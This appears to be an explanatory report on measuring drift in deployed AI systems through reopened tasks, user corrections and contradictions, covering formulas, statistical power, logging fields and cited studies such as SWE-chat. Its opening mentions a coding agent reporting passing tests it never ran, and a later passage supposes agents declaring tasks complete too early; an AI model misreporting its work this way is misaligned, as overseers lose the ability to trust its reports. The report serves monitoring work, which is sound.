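# Measuring drift in deployed AI systems from reopened tasks, user corrections and self-contradictions

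## What is drift in a deployed AI system, and why look for it in usage logs?

Drift in a deployed AI system is a change over time in how the system behaves on the same kind of input. A support assistant that used to ask for an order number before promising a refund, and now promises the refund first, has drifted. So has a coding agent that starts to report passing tests it never ran. The system includes the model (the trained network that produces the text), its prompts and settings, its tools and memory, the software that serves it, and the harness, the surrounding program that supplies the model with instructions, tools and context. Any of these can change without notice to the operator, the person or company that runs the system for its users. The operator also seldom has correct answers to check the system against, and so has reason to look for drift in the logs of ordinary use: tasks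 that users reopen, corrections they type, and contradictions in the transcript.

Let $X$ be a request together with its context, and let $Y$ be the system's output. Most AI systems answer with some randomness, so a given request has a distribution of possible outputs, $P_t(Y \mid X)$, at time $t$. Drift is a change in that distribution for the same $X$. Two other changes look much like drift from outside the system. The distribution of requests, $P(X)$, may change, as when an accounting assistant gets harder questions just before a tax deadline. Users' expectations may also change, so that they object in June to an answer they accepted in January.

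All of this feeds into anything an operator can count. Take the chance $r_t$ that a user corrects the system, with $c$ standing for a correction:

$$r_t = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} P_t(x)\,P_t(y \mid x)\,P_t(c \mid x, y)$$

Here $P_t(x)$ describes the traffic, $P_t(y \mid x)$ the system, and $P_t(c \mid x, y)$ the users' standards and their readiness to complain. Only a change in $P_t(y \mid x)$ is drift, and $r_t$ by itself does not reveal which factor moved. (When only the proportions of tasks or users change, the resulting movement in the overall rate is a mix shift.)

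The literature uses some of these words differently. Huyen (2022), in *Lecture 10. Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, uses "covariate shift" for a change in $P(X)$ and "concept drift" for a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. The latter resembles the definition above, except that $Y$ is the true answer. Huyen's example is a San Francisco apartment worth $2,000,000 before COVID-19 and $1,500,000 after it began. If a price model kept predicting $2,000,000, the right answer would have changed while the model stayed the same. Concept drift in that sense is closer to a change in what users expect. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses "drift" for the variation between repeated runs of an unchanged model. Here that variation counts as noise, and drift has to be distinguished from it.

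### Changes that leave the weights alone

An AI system's behaviour can change even when its model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort changes made after release by where they occur. Further training alters the model itself, as does quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to reduce running costs. A provider can also change what surrounds the model, including the system prompt, safety classifiers, document retrieval, tool access, the computing budget for each answer, and the rules that decide which model handles each request. The chatbot and the programming interface (API) may also differ, and a provider may switch models mid-session. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists possible effects on products built on such a service: lower accuracy, refusals of requests the system used to handle, and output that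 other software can no longer read.

A deployed system sometimes changes without anyone deciding to change it. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) note in *RADE* that a system near its resource limit may cut its context short, switch off a verifier or retrieve fewer documents. The same request could then get a worse result at a busy hour.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that changing one setting can change a model's behaviour. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model's answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model behaved steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan induced the fault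 on purpose, and large commercial models may respond differently. But operators do turn reasoning down to save money, and in a case like this one, the model's behaviour would change even though its weights had not.

A version name does not guarantee that the system behind it stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine providers they looked at expose dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, but only two publish a central table showing which dated version each general name, or alias, currently points to. The alias "deepseek-chat" has pointed to several successive model versions since it became available in May 2024. Even a dated identifier fixes only the model, and the prompt, classifiers and routing around it can still change.

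### Comparing two versions directly

The most direct check is to send the same requests to the old version and the new one. *RADE*, whose title stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, supplies a simple statistic for this:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a request from the deployment's traffic $\mathcal{D}$, and $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ produces: answer, abstain, escalate to a person, or authorize an action. In practice the operator runs both versions over a regression set, a stored collection of test requests, and counts the mismatches. If 30 of 500 requests get a different type of outcome, $D$ is 6%.

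Abbas and colleagues note that some of the mismatches counted by $D$ may be improvements, so a value above zero only identifies requests that someone should inspect. If 15 of those 30 requests went from refusal to answer and the other 15 from answer to refusal, then $D$ is 6% and the refusal rate is unchanged. $D$ also misses any change of content within one type of outcome. If a new version starts giving every customer the wrong refund deadline, it is still answering, so $D$ stays at zero. Abbas and colleagues propose scoring correctness as well, which again requires known correct answers.

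The formula ignores randomness because it allows each version only one outcome per request. If a system answers a borderline request 90% of the time and declines it 10% of the time, two runs will disagree 18% of the time ($1 - 0.9^2 - 0.1^2$) even though nothing has changed. Kaplan cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which repeated runs of the same version disagreed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. An operator therefore can't tell much from a $D$ of 6% without first running a null test, which compares two samples from an unchanged system.

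### What users supply instead

For some tasks, the correct answer becomes known later. Huyen's example is the arrival time that Google Maps predicts, which can be checked when the trip ends. Most work that people give to a language model can't be checked this way. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US standards agency NIST, quotes researchers who describe correct labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Asking users directly does not make up for the missing labels. A participant in one of NIST's workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or to answer only when unhappy.

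Average ratings can also hide failures. In a pilot for *MonitrLLM* (2026), 26 students submitted 194 reports on their ChatGPT conversations. Mean satisfaction was 4.19, yet the students reported that 23.1% of the interactions had failed. The failed interactions took about twice as many user turns (messages from the user). The pilot was very small, but it suggests that transcripts show problems that average ratings miss.

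Users also give feedback without being asked, and an operator with enough of it does not have to wait months for labels. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. Users corrected the agent, rejected its output or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%.

Users often react to a failure without writing anything. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a failure only when the developer objects in the log, and excludes cases where someone silently rejects the output or fixes the code by hand. Such cases may well be common. In *SWE-chat*, only 59.4% of agent-written code survived into the developers' saved work, and the largest loss was code that the developers chose not to keep. Failures that nobody notices produce no reaction.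 Failure rates measured from usage logs therefore probably understate how often a system fails, but they can still show drift if the share of failures that provokes a visible reaction stays roughly steady.

This report covers three such rates. The reopen rate is the share of tasks marked finished that someone takes up again for the same problem within a fixed time. The correction rate is the share of user turns in which the user says or shows that the system's work was wrong. The contradiction rate is the share of sessions, or of compared pairs of statements, in which the system makes incompatible claims without a good reason for the change. Measuring contradictions doesn't require any reaction from the user.

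### The log record

All three rates can draw on one common record.

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Time | Placing the event before or after a change |
| Pseudonymous user identifier | Telling many unhappy users from one user who complains often |
| Session and task identifiers | Linking a reopened task to the original |
| Task type | Comparing like with like |
| Model, prompt and harness versions, with settings | Tying a movement in the rate to a change in the system |
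| Judge version | Ruling out a change in the labelling |
| Event and denominator | Computing the rate |

Version fields are easy to overlook, and they can't be reconstructed later. Tang and colleagues could not break down the failures in their 20,574 coding sessions by model, partly because one of their two sources had not recorded which model was used. Even the agent's name was missing from 9,114 of the sessions (44%). Where a provider offers a dated model version, the log should record that instead of the alias.

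The judge is an AI model that labels log entries, for example as corrections. It makes mistakes, but Kaplan argues that its biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same. If the operator upgrades the judge halfway through, the biases may change and no longer cancel out.

The denominator is the number of times the event could have happened, and errors in it can go unnoticed. Baumann and colleagues give an example from their data, where sessions scored an average of 73.2 out of 100 for success. If abandoned sessions missing from the log made up 10% of all sessions, and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 65.9. At 30% it would be 51.2.

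These logs contain a lot of personal material, and replacing names with pseudonyms does not make them anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of activity can help an outsider identify a user, and another that the law may forbid sharing activity logs without consent. An operator can limit the exposure by running the judge inside its own systems, keeping the labels, and deleting the text after a set time, but then a better judge cannot relabel the old sessions later. Relying on volunteers, as *SWE-chat* does, avoids some of the problem but yields a sample of early adopters. *Article 72* of the EU's AI Act, in the official text published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on performance throughout the system's lifetime.

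### How large a change can a rate show?

arc42, a documentation project for software architects, defines drift detectability as the degree to which a system can detect and report meaningful deviations from a baseline within set limits of time, confidence and false alarms. Working out those limits takes a little arithmetic.

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of sessions contains some event, such as a contradiction. A single session, scored 1 or 0, has variance $p(1-p)$, and the average over $n$ independent sessions has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one:

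$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a 10% rate over 1,000 sessions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.09/1000} \approx 0.0095$, or 0.95 percentage points. About 95% of such samples will show a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, between 8.1% and 11.9%.

Comparing two weeks is harder because both measurements carry error. Their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.34 points. If the operator raises an alarm whenever two weeks differ by more than 1.96 times that, or 2.6 points, about 5% of comparisons with no true change will produce a false alarm. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more real changes.

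Power is the probability that a test detects a true change of a given size. If the true rate moves by exactly 2.6 points, the observed difference falls short of the threshold about half the time, so the power is only 50%. To reach the usual 80%, the true change must exceed the threshold by 0.84 standard errors, so the minimum detectable change is $(1.96 + 0.84) \times 1.34 \approx 3.8$ points. (For a rise it is nearer 4.1, because the variance grows with the rate.) A rise from 10% to 12% means a fifth more bad sessions, and this test would miss it about 70% of the time.

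Halving the standard error takes four times as many sessions, and detecting a rise in bad sessions from 10% to 11% with 80% power takes nearly 15,000 sessions in each period. A rise that small still matters in a busy system, because at a million sessions a week, one extra percentage point means 10,000 more bad sessions. Busy systems are therefore a poor fit for Huyen's suggestion that a difference is probably not worth worrying about if only a huge sample can reveal it.

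These figures also assume that sessions are independent, but twenty sessions from one user are not twenty independent pieces of evidence. In the related field of model evaluation, Kaplan cites a finding by Messing that typical pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If standard errors for usage rates were understated by as much, the 0.95 points above would be between 1.6 and 2.4.

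## How should a reopened task be defined and logged?

The operator needs an exact rule for counting reopened tasks before applying this arithmetic to them. The same user or anyone else on the same ticket may reopen a task.

Take the $n$ tasks that finished in some period. Let $f_i$ be the time of the system's last answer on task $i$, and $r_i$ the time when someone first came back to the problem (infinite if nobody did). With a window of $W$ days, the reopen rate is

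$$R_W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,r_i - f_i \le W\,]$$

The term in the sum equals 1 if the return came within the window and 0 otherwise, so a task that comes back three times still counts once. The formula doesn't define when a task is finished or which returns concern the same problem. Companies that sell AI support agents have had to write rules for this, because some of them charge by the resolved conversation.

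### Who declares the task finished?

A task can end when the user, the system or a member of staff declares it finished, or when a timer runs out. Intercom, a customer-service software company, bills for both confirmed and assumed resolutions by its AI agent, Fin. A resolution is confirmed if the customer writes something like "Ok thanks" after the last answer, and assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help, where 24 hours of silence counts as leaving. Under pricing rules introduced in 2024, its competitor Zendesk waits for 72 hours of inactivity and has an AI model check that the bot's answer was relevant.

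These choices can change the reopen rate substantially. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) puts Fin's average resolution rate at 67%. Suppose that 670 of 1,000 conversations are resolved, 70 confirmed and 600 assumed, and that within a week 2 of the confirming customers and 60 of the silent ones return with the same problem. (Apart from the 67%, these numbers are invented.) The reopen rate is 2.9% for confirmed resolutions and 9.3% for both kinds together. If the company waits 72 hours instead of 24 before assuming a resolution, and 30 of the 60 silent customers return between those two times and go on to a human agent, their conversations no longer count as resolved. The combined reopen rate falls to 32 out of 640, or 5.0%, even though the customers and the answers are the same.

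Customers can also seem to confirm that a task is finished when it isn't. aestandante (2026), in *Is there a way to make FIN AI to not abruptly close*, complained that customers who wrote "ok" or "got it" still had questions, and Intercom's support staff replied that closing the chat after such messages was expected behaviour. *Add a "Waiting for customer" state for Fin* (2026) describes a conversation that closes after the customer thanks Fin and promises to test the advice and report back. When that customer does report back, a simple log will show a reopened task even if the advice worked. SparrowDesk, another vendor, requires 24 hours without further messages even after a thank-you, which would catch some of these cases.

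Human support desks also use timers. Under the defaults in GitLab's *Zendesk Ticket Basics*, a ticket becomes solved after 14 days without a reply from the customer and closes seven days later. If the customer replies during those seven days, the ticket reopens even though nobody had finished the task.

A system's behaviour affects how many tasks count as finished, which is the denominator of the reopen rate. If Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies, Intercom records no resolution. If a system drifted towards asking more questions, some of its failures would therefore drop out of the reopen rate, and the operator would notice only by counting abandoned tasks separately. Coding agents usually report their own tasks as complete, so if an agent began to do this too early, more tasks would be recorded as finished and more of them would probably be reopened.

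An operator can avoid much of this trouble by applying one fixed rule to the raw message times, instead of relying on a vendor's status field, and by computing separate rates for tasks confirmed finished and tasks assumed finished. Measuring time from the last answer, as in the formula above, also keeps a longer timeout from shifting the window later.

### Which returns concern the same problem?

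The ticket system's own link between a customer's reply and the earlier ticket is the easiest evidence to collect, but how the system records it depends on settings. According to Zendesk's *What is the difference between a solved ticket and a closed ticket?*, a customer's reply reopens a solved ticket, while a reply to a closed ticket creates a follow-up ticket. Solved tickets close after four days by default, but a company can set the delay anywhere from one hour to 28 days. A company that shortened it to one hour would see almost no reopened tickets, whatever the quality of its answers. Counting follow-up tickets as well corrects for this, and it is possible because a follow-up can include the number of the closed ticket it came from, according to Zendesk's *Creating and updating tickets*.

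No such link exists when a customer gives up on the chat and sends an email. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, evidueMaker (2026) asked other Intercom users how often this happens, and nobody had a rate to report. One participant, with about 2,000 conversations a month, had found only a handful of false resolutions, some from customers who came back through another channel. Another outlined a method of exporting the resolved conversations and the contacts from every other channel, matching them by email address or phone number, flagging any contact within 72 hours (and again within seven days), and reading a sample to see which concern the same issue.

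To go beyond a sample, the operator needs text similarity software or a judge. Similarity software scores how alike two conversations are and accepts a match above some threshold. It can easily match complaints about two different late parcels, and it may miss that "my refund never came" and "why is my balance wrong?" are the same problem. A judge can read both conversations, but its errors can change the measured rate even when the system is as good as before. Suppose that after 1,000 finished tasks, 100 users return with the same problem and another 100 with a new request, and that the judge catches 90% of the true reopenings but also mislabels 10% of the new requests. It reports 90 + 10 = 100 reopenings, the correct total. If people then start using the system more and bring 200 new requests, while true reopenings stay at 100, the judge reports 90 + 20 = 110, and the measured rate rises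 from 10% to 11%.

Reopenings caused by thank-you messages need a separate category. Hope (2023), in *How to combat false ticket reopens!*, reported that over 25% of the company's tickets were reopening, and that more than 75% of those reopenings came from customers saying "thank you". If the figures were exactly 25% and 75%, the reopen rate without those messages would be about 6%. Freshservice's *Manage Reopening of Resolved/Closed Tickets With Thank You Detector* describes an AI filter that keeps a ticket closed only when it is more than 90% confident that the message is just a thank-you. The high threshold makes sense because "thanks, but it still doesn't work" has to count as a reopening. The operator should log the date when such a filter goes live, since on Hope's figures it could immediately cut the reopen rate by three quarters.

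With these distinctions, the common log record needs a few more fields:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Last answer | 3 June, 10:00 |
| Finish, and who or what declared it | 4 June, 10:00, after 24 hours of silence |
| Return, and its channel | 6 June, by email |
| Evidence for the match | Same customer; judge says same problem |
| Reason for return | Same problem, new request or thanks |
| Window ends | 17 June, 10:00 |

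### Incomplete follow-up

The last field helps keep recent work from looking better than it is. Suppose that 10% of tasks reopen within 14 days, and that half of those reopen by day 4. An operator changes the system's prompt on 1 June and checks that day's tasks on 5 June. Their reopen rate is 5%, against 10% for tasks from early May. The new prompt appears to have halved the rate because the other half of the reopenings haven't happened yet.

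A count without a cutoff has the same flaw. Intercom cancels a resolution whenever the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. This is fair to the buyer, but last month's resolutions have had less time to be cancelled than last year's, so the latest month will tend to look best.

One remedy is to compare cohorts (groups of tasks that finished in the same period) at equal age. The operator compares the 4-day rate for June with the 4-day rate for May, and does the same with the 14-day rates once both are complete. The cohorts should also cover the same days of the week, because the four days after a Thursday include a weekend and the four days after a Monday do not. Waiting for equal age delays the comparison. With a 14-day window, the rate for tasks finished from 1 to 7 June is not complete until 21 June. The 4-day rate is available sooner but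 is noisier, and in this example it takes about 2.1 times as many tasks to measure it with the same relative precision as the 14-day rate.

The other remedy is to estimate the whole time-to-reopening curve, using each task for as long as the operator has followed it. The standard method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, estimates the share reopened by time $t$ as

$$\hat F(t) = 1 - \prod_{t_j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

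Here $d_j$ is the number of tasks that reopen at time $t_j$, and $n_j$ is the number still under observation and not yet reopened just before $t_j$. In an example with 1,000 tasks followed for 14 days and 1,000 followed for only four, 50 from each group reopen by day 4, or 5% of all tasks. The newer group then drops out of the calculation, leaving 950 older tasks, of which another 50 reopen by day 14. With each period treated as one step, the estimate is $1 - (0.95 \times 900/950) = 10\%$. Dividing all 150 reopenings by all 2,000 tasks would give 7.5%.

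The method assumes that newer tasks will reopen as older ones did, and drift would make that assumption false. An operator looking for drift should therefore draw separate curves for tasks finished before and after a change, and compare them only up to the age that both groups have reached. Users who cancel their accounts also break the assumption, because they differ from users whom the operator hasn't followed for long, so the operator should log each cancellation as a separate entry.

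The curve also helps in choosing a window. If it has nearly flattened by day 14, waiting until day 30 adds few real reopenings and more unrelated requests that the judge may mislabel. But some failures surface late. The practitioner blog tianpan.co recommends measuring at 7, 30 and 90 days because a wrong refund quote may only come back months later as a disputed card payment.

### Reopened bugs and reverted code

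Software teams counted reopened bug reports long before they had AI agents. *Developer Prioritization in Bug Repositories* (2017) used 1,530 reports from Eclipse, a programming tool. Developers had reopened 246 of them (16%). Researchers use that data set to predict reopenings, so its rate may not be typical of Eclipse as a whole. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) describes a detection rule that AI logs could borrow, which counts several status changes within five minutes as one. A rule like this would keep a mistaken click that is quickly reversed from being logged as a reopened task.

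Bugs can be reopened for reasons other than a bad fix. *Debt-Prone Bugs* (2017) gives unclear descriptions and missing information as causes. *Anvaya* (2015), which analysed the event log of an issue tracker, found that developers also reopened bugs they had marked "won't fix" or had wrongly marked as duplicates. An AI system's equivalent of "won't fix" is a refusal. Repeats of requests the system refused should be counted in a separate rate from returns to work it claimed to have completed.

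In code, the nearest equivalent to a reopened task is a revert, a change that undoes an earlier one. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests (proposed code changes) from five coding agents with a matched human baseline. Developers reverted 6.1% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those from people and 14.5% of those from the agent Devin. The average revert rate across all agents could therefore change just because a team switched agents.

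Later edits to a line of code are a much less precise signal. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines in 215 open-source projects and found that developers did not modify agents' code sooner than human code. A follow-up analysis, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), found that only about a third of the commits that modified either kind were corrective. The choice of definition can easily decide the result. In the follow-up analysis, including vendored code (outside libraries copied into a project) raised the share of human lines that developers later modified from 30.1% to 50.3%. The length of the observation window also mattered. Developers modified agent and human code at almost the same rate in the first 14 days, and a difference built up only later.

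*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. This evidence is not enough to conclude that the company doubled its output with no loss of quality.

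The company's share divides the reverts in a period by all the pull requests in the same period, whereas a reopen rate follows each change forward to see whether someone undoes it. If developers always revert 5% of each month's changes a month later, and volume jumps from 1,000 to 2,000 changes a month, the next reading is 50 reverts out of 2,000, or 2.5%. Growth at this company was gradual (total volume tripled over about a year), so a one-month lag would lower the share by only about a tenth. The number of reverts still rose. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold, against 1.8-fold for all pull requests.

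Developers can also repair bad code without reverting it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, but finding out how many repaired new AI-written code would require data from the issue tracker. He and colleagues checked whether authors opened a fix in the same repository within seven days of merging a change. Authors did so 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled changes, but they also opened new features 4.8 points more often, so they may have been busier. Operators could copy this comparison by tracking how often users return with new requests as well as with the same problem. If both rise together, heavier use is a more likely explanation than worse answers.

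Finally, someone has to notice a fault before they can revert the change that caused it. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. He and colleagues read the stable revert share as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because a flood of obviously broken code would probably have led to more reverts, but the revert share would not have reflected slow damage to maintainability or defects that nobody had found yet.

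### How the rate can fall without better work

An operator can lower a reopen rate by making tasks harder to reopen. After finding the thank-you messages, Hope's company began requiring customers to include the tag "#reopen" in their replies. Without it, the ticket went back to solved and was left out of the reopening figures. This excludes the thank-you messages, but it also excludes real problems from customers who missed the instruction, unless someone corrects the record. Atlassian's *Limit Customer Issue Reopening to X Days After Resolution* shows how to let customers reopen a request for a limited time and tell later ones to start a new request. There are good reasons for such a limit, but shortening it lowers the reopen count even if nothing else changes.

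Handing difficult work to people has a similar effect. Gladly's *How do you know if your AI is actually working?* (2026) gives reopen rates for AI and human agents at three companies, including 17.3% for AI and 32.9% for humans at a financial technology firm. Gladly sells the AI and does not state a follow-up window. If the AI handled the easy questions and people got the rest, a gap like that could appear even if their answers were equally good.

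The rate can also fall because users give up. Suppose the system fails on 200 of 1,000 finished tasks and half of those users come back, for a reopen rate of 10%. Later it fails on 300 of 1,000, but only 30% of those users come back because users have learned that it doesn't help. The rate is now 9%, although failures have risen by half. Billing rules may count some of these failures as successes. Intercom charges when a frustrated customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, and Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* describes a setting that counts a conversation as resolved even if the customer asked for a person but then didn't supply further details.

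The most direct check is to read a random sample of finished tasks that nobody reopened. One customer, commenting on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, examined 100 tickets and found that about 30% of those counted as automated resolutions should not have been. The customer noted that human staff may take more than 72 hours to reply in busy seasons, so the timer can record a success while the user is still waiting. tianpan.co suggests auditing 50 sessions a month. If 30% of those are failures, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 43%, so an audit of that size can reveal that a reopen rate is badly misleading but can't track small monthly changes.

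## How should a user correction be defined and logged?

Users may take days to reopen a failed task, but they usually correct the system in their next message. A correction rate can therefore show a change in the system within a day. However, corrections are hard to distinguish from ordinary requests. "Make it shorter" may be a complaint about a rambling summary or just the next step in editing one.

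Let $N$ be the number of user turns in a period that follow some output from the system. For each of them, let $c_i$ equal 1 if the user corrects the system, and 0 otherwise. The correction rate is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

$N$ leaves out the message that opens a session, because the system has not done anything yet. Counting it would make the rate depend on session length. Suppose users correct the system in 30% of the turns where they could. The rate over all turns would be 24% with five user turns per session and 20% with three, even though the system and users are the same. A session with only one user turn adds nothing to $N$. Such sessions can be common. In the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, the median session with OpenAI's Codex had a single user message, against five for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

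### Kinds of correction and how to capture them

An operator can capture corrections from interface events such as a press of the stop button, from text rules that flag words like "undo", or from a judge that reads each message in context.

| Event | Example | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| Stated correction | "The invoice is from March, not May" | Judge |
| Rejection | "Undo that" | Judge, text rule or undo button |
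| Failure report | "The export still crashes" | Judge, or text rule for pasted error messages |
| Interruption | The user stops the agent halfway | Interface event |
| Rephrased request | The user asks for the same thing in other words | Judge or text similarity |
| Regenerated answer | The user presses "try again" | Interface event |
| Manual edit | The user rewrites a paragraph before sending it | Comparison of the output with the saved version |

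Baumann and colleagues use the first three as labels in *SWE-chat* and group them as "pushback". Rephrasing is a feedback type in the scheme that Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) applied to general chat in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. It is easy to miss because the user may never say the first answer was bad.

An interface event records what the user did but not why. In *SWE-chat*, the step in which an agent presents its finished plan made up 0.1% of all tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Many of those users had probably read the plan and wanted to change it before the agent touched any code. A user may also regenerate a poem out of curiosity, or edit an email only to add a personal line. It is safer to count such an event in $C$ only when the user's next message confirms the objection, and to track the raw events separately as interruptions per agent turn,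 regenerations per answer, and edits per saved output.

Text rules are cheap to run and stay the same until someone edits them, but they make crude mistakes. A rule that looks for "wrong" will flag "nothing wrong with that" and miss "I asked for euros". A model judge can get both right, but it costs more and its behaviour may change with its version. An operator who runs a simple rule alongside the judge can compare their correction rates if the judge's rate suddenly jumps.

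Feedback buttons get too few clicks to measure a rate on their own, but the clicks help in writing the judge's instructions. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Meta read hundreds of sessions that users of an in-house coding assistant had marked "Dislike", and derived categories of misbehaviour from them, such as ignoring instructions and getting stuck in loops. They then ran a judge for each category on 10% of daily traffic. In a sample of nearly 43,000 agent runs, the judges found at least one misbehaviour in 29%, including in runs that nobody had disliked.

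### Telling a correction from a new request

Baumann and colleagues' judge counts as a "correction" any message that supplies missing context, fixes a misunderstanding, or changes the requirements or direction of the task. A user who decides to skip the tests after all is therefore counted as pushing back, even if the agent did nothing wrong. New tasks, questions and routine changes, such as a different button colour, do not count. In unclear cases, words like "undo" and "wrong" count as evidence of pushback. This definition suits a study of how much steering agents need, but it is too broad for detecting drift, because the rate would rise if users became less decisive.

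The operator can separate corrections of the system's errors from other kinds of follow-up by asking whether the system already had what it needed to get the work right. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later objects that it should be vegan. The objection is a correction if the user had mentioned being vegan at the start, and added information otherwise. A user who now wants soup has changed the goal, and one who asks for a matching wine has moved on to the next step.

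Cases like the vegan pasta are common. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify whether each piece of real feedback would apply to every user who asked the same question, and only 47.9% met that test. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications. Their test differs from the one above, since a system can also ignore a personal preference that the user had stated. But it suggests that about half of what looks like criticism in chat logs concerns one person's wishes.

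Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) give a more detailed rule for changed goals in *SWE-WhatIf*. They built simulated users that can replay a recorded coding session with a different agent, which requires reconstructing what the real user wanted. They record two requests if new information leads the user to replace one with another, and they note what would cause the user to drop the first. They record only one if the user just makes the same request more exact. A question and the request that follows from its answer count as two. In one session, a review of the agent's patch suggested adding a short hint for people who use the program, and the user then asked for it. This counted as a new request because the user had just learned of the idea from the review, and the patch had not been wrong.

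This rule identifies changed goals but not errors, since a user can make a request more exact either because the agent ignored a detail or because the user forgot to mention it. In the same session, the user stopped the agent as it began to edit the code and asked for a new branch (a separate line of development) first. Nothing in Kim and colleagues' account suggests that the user had asked for one earlier. This would count as pushback under *SWE-chat*'s rules but as added information under the test above, unless the project's standing instructions already required branches. The judge should therefore be given everything that the system was given, including instructions from the harness.

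Outright changes of goal may be the smaller problem. Kim and colleagues reconstructed 491 requests from 89 sessions, and only six came with a condition for dropping them. Baumann and colleagues classified between 4.6% and 8.0% of sessions as belonging to users who change their minds midway, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Both figures come from developers working on code, and someone planning a holiday might change goals far more often.

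### What *SWE-chat* measured

The September 2026 release of *SWE-chat* contains sessions from more than 700 public code repositories, with over 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. The developers had all installed a logging tool from Entire.io, a company whose own repository supplied about 16% of the sessions. The headline figure of 50% combines a pushback rate of 45.7% with an interruption rate of 4.5%, and it covers only the sessions with Claude Code.

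For manual edits, Baumann and colleagues replayed every change an agent made to a file, tagged each line with its origin, and compared the result with the version that the developer committed (saved to the project's history). This gives two measures:

$$\text{coding efficiency} = \frac{\text{agent lines in the commit}}{\text{all lines the agent wrote}} \qquad \text{survival rate} = \frac{\text{agent lines in the commit}}{\text{agent lines in its final draft}}$$

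The 59.4% given earlier is the coding efficiency, and the survival rate was 65.4%. Coding efficiency counts a line as wasted if the agent later rewrote it, and such rewriting typically followed pushback. The survival rate is therefore the better choice for an operator who wants a signal that adds information beyond the correction rate. Both measures cover only the 47.7% of sessions that Baumann and colleagues could match cleanly to a commit.

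An AI judge assigns the pushback labels. Two of the researchers first labelled 90 prompts independently. They agreed on 88.9% of the four-way labels (correction, rejection, failure report and no pushback) and 94.4% of the two-way labels (pushback or not). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.83 and 0.89. They then settled their differences and tested AI models against 100 agreed labels. The model they chose, Qwen3.5-9B, matched 67% of the four-way labels and 79% of the two-way ones. GPT-5.4 matched 74% and 83% but cost much more, because the judge has to read the whole preceding conversation for every prompt. Baumann and colleagues caution against taking the labels at face value.

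A judge that is right 79% of the time makes real changes look smaller. Let $p$ be the true rate, $a$ the share of true pushback that the judge catches, and $b$ the share of other turns that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

$$m = a\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

When the true rate $p$ rises, the measured rate $m$ rises by $(a-b)$ times as much. If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of turn, flagging 79% of corrections ($a = 0.79$) and 21% of ordinary turns ($b = 0.21$), a true rise of 5 percentage points appears as a rise of 2.9. The measured rate is roughly right when the true rate is near 45%, but at a true rate of 10% it would be 27%, and most of the flagged turns would be false alarms. An operator with a low correction rate therefore needs a judge that rarely flags ordinary turns, even if it misses some corrections.

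The judge also needs to be tested on ordinary traffic. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small, now old model, on short excerpts that all contained feedback, and it found 69% of the cases. On complete conversations it found 36%, and 39% of the turns it flagged contained no feedback. Newer models probably do better, but a test on hand-picked examples can overstate any model's accuracy.

### Why the April and September figures differ

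*SWE-chat* first appeared in April 2026. Tang and colleagues cite a pushback rate of 41% from that release, in which 44% of agent code survived into commits. By September, the pushback rate was 45.7% and the survival rate was 59.4%, so the agents had apparently got worse by the first measure and much better by the second.

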